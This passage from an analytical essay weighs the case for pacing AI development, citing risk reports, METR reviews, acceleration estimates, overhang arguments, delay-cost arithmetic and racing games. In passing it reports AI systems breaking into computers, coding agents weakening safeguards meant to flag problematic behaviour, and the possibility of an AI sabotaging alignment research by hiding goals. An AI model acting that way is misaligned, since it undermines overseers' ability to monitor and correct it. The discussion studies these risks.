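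Some incidents also took much longer to find, which makes the speed with which people regained control less reassuring. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company didn't discover a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

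The companies' different records are also weak evidence of how safe each company is. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck. Benton expects much worse if the pace continues and the industry does not prioritize safety more.

### Low risk because of limited ability

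Companies do try to estimate this risk themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of its models covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic bases its assessment on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about.

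On 20 October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

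The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues judged independently but worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they would probably have missed a serious problem that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

To see why the reason for a low risk matters, it helps to split the risk into three parts:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{able, if it tries}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail, if it is able}).$$

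Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance of being capable of it if it tries, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it is capable. The risk is then 0.05%. If its successor has a 50% chance of being capable, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%, even though the successor's alignment and the safeguards are no worse. Suppose instead that the first model already had a 50% chance of being capable, and the risk was 0.05% because it had only a 0.2% chance of trying. Even a successor that was certain to be capable would then only double the risk, to 0.1%.

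METR's judgment is closer to the first case. If METR is right, Anthropic's low rating describes the models of July 2026 and will become outdated as models improve, unless alignment or safeguards improve at least as fast. The example is probably too optimistic, because a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards, which would raise the third factor as well. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

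This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They expect people to keep improving controls as AI improves, and METR's review covers one company's controls in mid-2026. But someone who hopes to rely on controls would want evidence that controls alone already keep the risk low, and METR's reviewers did not find enough.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely more powerful AI systems are to work against human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model that scores well on an alignment test is aligned or has learned in training to pass such tests.

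Capabilities can meanwhile change within months. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time for risks from AI systems that do AI research. METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

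## How fast AI-run research could outrun oversight

Overseers learn about a system by working with it, and each new model makes some of that knowledge out of date. The more often new models arrive, the less time overseers have to catch up. If AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, as Good expected, they may improve faster than people can learn to oversee them.

### How the loop works

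Suppose a company trains a new model and puts thousands of copies to work on AI research. The copies suggest changes to the training method, write code and run experiments to test them. A successful change lets the company train a more capable model with the same computing power. The company then trains the next model using these changes and any extra computing power it has acquired. That model is a better researcher, so it finds the next improvements sooner.

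Each round makes research faster, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes research $s$ times as fast, and that the next doubling takes $h$ times as much research as the last one. If one doubling takes $T_n$ months, the next takes

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \cdot \frac{h}{s}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling makes research twice as fast ($s = 2$). If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last ($h = 1.5$), the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Any number of doublings would then fit into 48 months, though in practice something the formula leaves out would stop the process before then. If $h = 2$, every doubling takes 12 months. If $h = 3$, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though each model is a better researcher than the one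 before.

A shortage of computing power lowers $s$, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the speed of research is the square root of their product. Four times the labour with the same computers then makes research only twice as fast.

Experiments that take a fixed time also lower $s$. If an experiment requires six days of work and a four-day training run, doing the work ten times as fast shortens the total from 10 days to 4.6. Even infinitely fast researchers would need four days. Researchers could run smaller experiments or several at once, but small experiments can mislead and simultaneous ones need more computers.

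By early 2026, observers disagreed about where the automation of AI research would lead. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who thought full automation was coming and might leave people less able to understand and control AI, and others who saw an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already used.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

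Faster research is a problem for control only if oversight fails to keep up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight people achieve. Oversight here includes understanding the research and using that understanding to steer it. The paper also distinguishes the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, which consists of expertise, staff and tools. A company with excellent monitoring tools can still have a wide gap if its researchers are too rushed to use them.

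Automation can narrow the gap between research and oversight. If agents do the routine coding, people have more time to check results. Agents leave more complete records than human researchers do, and a company can monitor them constantly, which few employees would accept. Agents can also help build better oversight tools, and more capable agents may make fewer mistakes.

But automation can also widen the gap between research and oversight. A company that needs fewer researchers may keep fewer people who can check the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from writing the code themselves. Agents run more experiments and make more decisions each day, and people may find some of the results hard to follow. If each new model is a bigger advance over the last, a mistaken decision to train one does more damage. The time that agents save may not improve oversight,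 because researchers can spend it on making models more capable.

Chan and colleagues also think that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure.

Small differences in speed add up quickly. In another example with invented numbers, capability doubles every 4 months and oversight capacity every 8. After 16 months, capability has grown 16-fold and oversight capacity fourfold, so the ratio between them is four times what it was. If capability also doubled every 8 months, both would have grown fourfold and the ratio would not have changed. More generally, if capability doubles every $a$ months and oversight capacity every $b$ months, then after $t$ months the ratio has grown by a factor of

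$$2^{\,t/a \,-\, t/b}.$$

This is the basic reasoning behind proposed speed limits on AI research. It assumes that the need for oversight rises in proportion to capability, which nobody has shown, and that slowing capability doesn't affect oversight. If overseers depend on the newest models for their tools, a slowdown will hold them back too. If it stretched the doubling time of oversight capacity from 8 months to 12, the ratio of capability to oversight capacity would still grow by about 60% in 16 months, though that is much less than the fourfold growth expected without a slowdown.

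Slowing the growth of AI capabilities may also take more than restricting the newest model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that after the company tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, and the total hardly changed.

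### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including unreleased models' scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

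The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3.

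Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, making the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so their scores are a poor guide to its pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased internal models make that hard to believe, but the public can see the acceleration clearly only if the company lets someone look at them.

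METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One may be the spread of models that reason before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of its four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because these models improve two to three times as fast as others. METR's baseline includes months before they were common, so part of the doubling may come from comparing them with models that improved more slowly.

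Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Progress could therefore be fastest on well-specified tasks, where a program or another model can grade the result. Overseers can check this work most easily, which would be somewhat reassuring, but it includes breaking into computers, where success is easy to verify, and that is one of the skills that most threaten control.

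Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's supporting analysis too. Anthropic's reason is understandable for a company that worries about the pace of the field, but the people who would have to decide whether to slow down can't see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

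### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But readers would hardly have guessed from it how close to 2 the company was.

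In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, based on METR's report, the company had already crossed it. They differ partly over how to read an uncertain figure near 2. A threshold that includes expectations can give warning before the acceleration arrives, but outsiders then have to trust the company's forecast.

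### What a doubling implies

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, so the argument starts from the public estimate.

AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If each contributed half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If better methods contributed two thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for some uncertainty.

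Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In the square-root model, doing this 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computers takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Finding ideas faster also uses them up sooner, so the required speed-up keeps rising. Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the speed-up required now is about tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

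The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If better methods provided half of earlier progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, progress at $R$ times the old pace requires $(2R-1)^2$ times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is 2.6 times the labour for $R = 1.3$, 9 times for $R = 2$ and 25 times for $R = 3$. METR considers all three values of $R$ plausible, so we can't tell from its estimate alone whether AI is a very good assistant or something closer to a new workforce.

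A survey at OpenAI points to the lower end. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If staff were interchangeable, 60 people with agents would be worth about 100 without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. This estimate is rough because staff are not interchangeable and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, even hypothetically. The survey also concerns a different company, but its result is still hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain.

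### Agent labour at OpenAI

Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to the company's September report. The Rundown AI reports that the figure was 5.7 per researcher by October.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the August figure as more than three days of research output for every human day. But the figure measures running time, so an agent that works for eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total.

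In October, agents finished without human help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not account for the whole increase. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote the code for running finished models.

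People still made most of the large decisions. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the company's November report credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

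### Choosing experiments and writing code

If experiments are the bottleneck, choosing them well matters more than writing code quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A company whose models could do this reliably would waste less computing power on bad ideas, so a shortage of computers would slow the loop less.

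But choosing between two given ideas is much easier than deciding what a frontier developer should work on next. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticized their agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that their own ideas would stay better than the agents'.

Code and experiments are easier to count, but the counts are harder to interpret. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottleneck. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown.

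Thomas Kwa of METR used a rise of about eightfold in Anthropic's code output by the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's researchers. If coding used to take half their time and their other work was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would only let them do twice as much other work, and they could use at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore means either that other work is not a strict bottleneck or that some of the code has little value. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions behind the estimate.

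Code output can rise eightfold while the pace of progress only doubles, because the two figures measure different stages of the work. Code output and OpenAI's agent-workdays measure activity, success rates measure how often tasks are completed, and METR's index measures the abilities of the resulting models. A large increase at one stage can produce a smaller one at the next if the people or computers there are already busy. Lines of code are therefore a poor basis for inferring research progress, but this hardly weakens METR's estimate, which is based on the models themselves.

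### How fast oversight is growing

There is much less evidence about how fast oversight capacity is growing. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. At that pace, they would double in about ten months. Agent labour grew by more than 80% in roughly two months, if the August and October figures are comparable. Safety research is only one source of oversight capacity, and agent labour is measured in running time rather than capability, so neither trend can be used directly in the worked example. But the amount of work that should be checked is growing faster than the effort going into safety.

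An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours of work, so a researcher who spends two hours a day checking it has less than three minutes for each hour. Most of that work may need only a glance.

Errors in AI-produced research can go unnoticed until after release. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Outside mathematicians could look for the mistakes because the work was public, and correcting them was easy. A similar mistake in a company's training code might affect a new model before anyone noticed it.

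AI agents sometimes work on the oversight tools themselves. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. In that case, the agents reduced the capacity for oversight while adding to the work that needed it.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies track such incidents, along with how researchers divide their time, which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, and how many faults go undetected in review. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

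## What a slowdown would buy and what it would cost

A slowdown gives overseers more time, which helps only if they can use it well. Amodei thinks the question about slowing AI was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and in 2023 he had no good answer. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

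Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but can't stop. By November 2026, Amodei had changed his mind and wanted to slow AI progress as well as steer it, though he still opposed stopping it.

### Five uses for an extra year

Supporters of pacing mention at least five things that people could do with the time, and most of them require access to frontier models.

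| Use | Example | Does it need frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Studying failures | Replaying an incident with the details changed, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5 | Yes, sometimes including unreleased ones |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Building monitors that read a model's internal activity | Partly: researchers can develop methods on small models but must test them on large ones |
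| Security | Fixing flaws in critical software before attackers find them | Yes to find the flaws, no to install the repairs |
| Public deliberation | Debating and passing a law | No |
| Automated alignment research | Having AI agents propose and test ways to make models safer | Yes |

Security work is urgent however fast AI develops. Pachocki writes of a "narrow window" for using the best available models to protect critical systems. A slowdown would give defenders more time to do this, if attackers don't get equally good models in the meantime.

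Public deliberation needs no special access, but a year may not be long enough if political institutions are as slow as Amodei's comparison with Treebeard suggests.

### Safety research on yesterday's models

Critics of the 2023 letter objected that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on GPT-4 or something weaker. A long halt at GPT-4 might have denied researchers reasoning monitoring, one of their best oversight tools, which Pachocki says was made possible by advances in reasoning models. But it would also have delayed the models that most need oversight.

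*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) builds this objection into a model of when to slow down. Until developers have a system capable enough to launch as artificial general intelligence, researchers can study only its precursors. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once they can study the system itself. Safety research would advance very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then for several years at roughly the rate before the system existed, after which it would become very slow. Bostrom's motto is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the best time to pause is just after the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely.

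Amodei's argument fits this account if the AI systems of 2026 already resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for some of the expected gains from studying them to have begun. MIRI would deny that they are that similar. A pause before deployment also helps only if developers can contain the system while they study it, and the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test, suggests that they may not be able to.

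The objection is weaker against pacing than against a halt, because researchers still get new models, just later. Under Anthropic's waiting period, safety researchers don't have to wait.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Pachocki doubts that people will soon have a satisfactory theory of how trained behavior carries over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also puts great weight on automated alignment research, because human researchers are "too scarce and slow". (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

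Some evidence suggests that AI can do this work. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. But the comparison involved only two people and a problem on which researchers could measure improvement, which they can't do for much of alignment. Agents also still needed help with long tasks. Fortune reported that at OpenAI in August, people had to step in at least once during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

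The plan to have AI systems solve alignment is circular. A system able to solve alignment may also be able to sabotage the solution, for example by recommending a training method that passes every test but leaves its successor with the same hidden goals. To trust the work, people need either an AI researcher that is already aligned, which is what they hoped the work would produce, or a reliable way to check alignment research.

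The usual solution is to do alignment research with AI systems that are capable enough to help but not yet very dangerous. Suppose that, at the current pace, developers would take six months to get from those systems to very dangerous ones. At half that pace they would take a year, and the same number of AI agents could do twice as much alignment work in the meantime. This is why Carlsmith thinks time still matters even if AI systems do all the research.

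But nobody knows whether the two levels come in that order. The agents of 2026 could already break into companies but still needed supervision on a day's research, which isn't encouraging.

A slowdown could also give alignment researchers more computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures on how they use their computing power and then shift some of it away from capabilities research. In their illustration, a company cuts the share it spends on capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Safety researchers would then have nearly three times the computing power as well as more time.

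### What accumulates during a slowdown

During a slowdown, chipmakers keep making better chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the slowdown ends, developers may be able to use all of this at once. People call this accumulated potential an "overhang". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as how much leading labs could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by training with more computing power.

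A lot depends on whether developers return to their old rate of progress afterwards or catch up to where they would have been. If progress stops for $L$ years and developers then immediately recover a share $c$ of what they missed, any capability beyond that jump arrives late by

$$\text{delay} = L(1-c).$$

A two-year halt delays AI development by two years if developers make up none of the lost progress afterward, and by one year if they make up half. If they make up all of it, there is no delay, and two years of progress arrive in one jump, with no intermediate models to study.

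*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people often confuse the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful with the claim that it makes a pause harmful on balance. The formula supports only the first claim. The second is true only if the jump does more damage than the research done during the pause prevents. That could happen, especially if the pause comes so early that researchers learn little from it.

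Full recovery seems unlikely, because much larger training runs take practice and companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them.

 

Better algorithms are harder to restrict than chips. Carlsmith notes that research on algorithms is difficult to monitor, so any computing power outside the limits can do more as algorithms improve.

Larsen and Dean's proposal would also leave an overhang, because a company could move its chips from customers back to research on the day the cap ended. Lifting the cap in steps would avoid most of the jump, if the agreement lasted long enough to allow it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but thinks pacing is different because it means "flattening the curve".

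Less careful developers may also catch up. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work underground, into less cooperative states, or, if the pause exempts national security, into military programs. A leader that slows down alone can use its lead to take precautions, but only until a competitor catches up. Amodei proposes coordination, but its effectiveness depends on how well rivals comply.

Bostrom also warns of two political dangers. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. A pause could become a permanent ban that nobody originally wanted.

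### How much time the proposals would buy

If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares think, a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland's estimate of many years already allows for the AI companies' "nebulous" plans to use AI to speed up safety research.

A short slowdown could help by making a longer one possible. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

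The measures that Amodei has put numbers on would buy much less. Lifland's group modelled them and got these median delays, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

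The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is much smaller than the totals Häggström got by adding up the waits, because developers keep doing research with the previous model while they wait.

On this model, Amodei's speed limit would not provide the year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk. Most of that time would have to come from his proposal to block models with inadequate safeguards, and nobody can estimate that delay until someone sets the thresholds. He also needs to give more support for the good outcome he expects. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

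Carlsmith argues that if people reject slowing down altogether but admit that humanity's survival might realistically require restraint, then in those scenarios "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for having the option to slow down, but it doesn't settle when to use it.

### The cost of a year's delay

Delay has victims of its own. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, getting it a year later costs 30 million lives. In a population of 8 billion, that equals the expected loss from a risk of about 0.4 percentage points that everyone dies:

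$$\frac{0.5 \times 60\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} = 0.375\%.$$

On these assumptions, a year's delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. The threshold moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Lives lost through delay | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 30 million | 0.375 |
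| AI prevents a tenth | 6 million | 0.075 |
| AI prevents all of them | 60 million | 0.75 |
| AI prevents half, but the delay is only four months | 10 million | 0.125 |
| AI prevents half, but the slowdown holds back only a quarter of that benefit | 7.5 million | 0.09 |
| AI prevents half, and a catastrophe would kill half of humanity | 30 million | 0.75 |

Whether the required reduction is plausible depends on the initial risk. If someone puts that risk at 10%, a year's delay has to remove about a twenty-seventh of it. At 1%, the delay has to remove more than a third. Below 0.375%, even eliminating the risk would not make up for what a year's delay loses on this count. That loss is therefore a serious objection for people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts, but almost irrelevant for MIRI. The reduction must also be net of any risk that the slowdown adds through an overhang or a less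 careful rival.

If hospitals take 20 years to make full use of advanced AI, a year's delay still shifts the whole process by a year. The loss is about the same size as it would be with fast adoption, but it falls mostly in later decades, unless other medical progress would have closed the gap by then.

Counting years of life instead of lives changes the threshold more. If a prevented death gives someone ten more years, while extinction takes about 40 years from each person alive, the threshold falls from 0.375 to about 0.09 percentage points. But if AI could also stop aging, the people it saved would gain centuries and extinction would take centuries from everyone else too, so the threshold would go back up.

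All of this counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, while a year's delay would deprive them of very little. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can in theory be the best choice if it lowers the risk of extinction.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom sets aside future generations and asks what is best for people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people would also die without superintelligence, as 170,000 now do every day.

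The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

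That startling 97% has little bearing on pacing, because supporters of pacing don't propose never. A patient who would accept a 50% risk today may still wait a year for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and safety research makes it decline continuously at rate $r$, the best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

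where $m_0 = 1/40$ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after it. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay.

With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

The wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting is useless if research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. In the 50% case, people would launch when the risk had fallen to about 3.4%.

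The model probably overstates how impatient people are over short periods. A death rate of 1/40 means 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time. Using the current death rate of about 0.78% in the formula lengthens the 2.6-year wait to roughly 4.3 years.

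Caring less about the distant future usually favors waiting, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life. Giving priority to the worst off favors speed, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Even people who accept every number in the model could reasonably want different dates, depending on their age and health.

Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper favors moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence, but it also often recommends a pause of months or a few years once such a system exists, about as long as the slowdown Amodei wants. Bostrom and Amodei differ more over when to slow down than over how long. Bostrom also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and the paper's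 preface warns that a full answer would need to include other important factors.

Better medicine would mean fewer people die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline can be cut by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. This strengthens Fist and Khan's case for moving talent and computing power from automated AI research to applied tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world.

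## Would competing developers keep an agreement?

A company that signs an agreement with competitors to slow down can still race in secret. How tempted it is to do so depends partly on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, as a small game with invented numbers illustrates.

### A game between two companies

Two equal companies compete for a prize worth 100. They split it equally if both slow down or both race. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 18% if one races and 20% if both race. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and costs each company a further amount $L$, so a company whose share is $S$ can expect

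$$(1-p)\,S - p\,L,$$

where $p$ is the chance of catastrophe. For example, if $L = 100$, a company that races alone can expect $0.82 \times 80 - 0.18 \times 100 = 47.6$.

| | $L = 100$ | $L = 300$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 42.5 each | 32.5 each |
| One races | 47.6 for the racer, −1.6 for the other | 11.6 for the racer, −37.6 for the other |
| Both race | 20 each | −20 each |

When $L$ is 100, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 47.6 instead of 42.5 if the rival slows down, and 20 instead of −1.6 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 20 each, although each would get 42.5 if both slowed down.

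When $L$ is 300, a company earns 32.5 if both it and its rival slow down, but only 11.6 if it races alone. If it expects its rival to race, it races too. Slowing down is the better choice if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to slow down.

The prize and the odds are the same in both cases, but the loss the company expects is different. If it believes the loss would be below about 139, it needs the threat of a penalty to keep the agreement. Above that, it needs only assurance that its rival is keeping the agreement. Above roughly 1,180, it would slow down even if it knew that its rival was racing.

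The two cases require very different inspectors. With $L = 100$, the expected penalty has to exceed the 5.1 that a company gains by racing alone. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the penalty must be more than 51, which is more than the company expects to earn by complying. With $L = 300$, a mediocre inspector may be enough. Suppose a company gives its rival a 40% chance of slowing down, which is slightly too low for the company to slow down itself. If an inspector who misses half of all violations visits the rival and finds none, that chance rises to $0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5)$, or 57%, and the company slows down too.

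The companies may also disagree about the size of the loss. If one puts it at 100 and the other at 300, the first will race, and the second will race because it expects the first to. An agreement without penalties can therefore fail if just one company isn't very worried. Public statements don't help much in identifying that company, because even an executive who isn't very worried has a reason to sound worried if it persuades rivals to slow down.

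In practice, companies face this choice again with every new model, so they can punish one another for cheating without fines. If a company with $L = 100$ cheats and its rival races from then on, the cheater gains 5.1 once and loses 22.5 in each later round, ignoring the chance that a catastrophe ends the game. The threat of this loss deters cheating if rivals detect it quickly and the company cares about later rounds. A company may not care about them if it expects one fast burst of recursive self-improvement to put it permanently ahead.

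### Racing to the precipice

Companies can also choose how much safety to give up, instead of just racing or slowing down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

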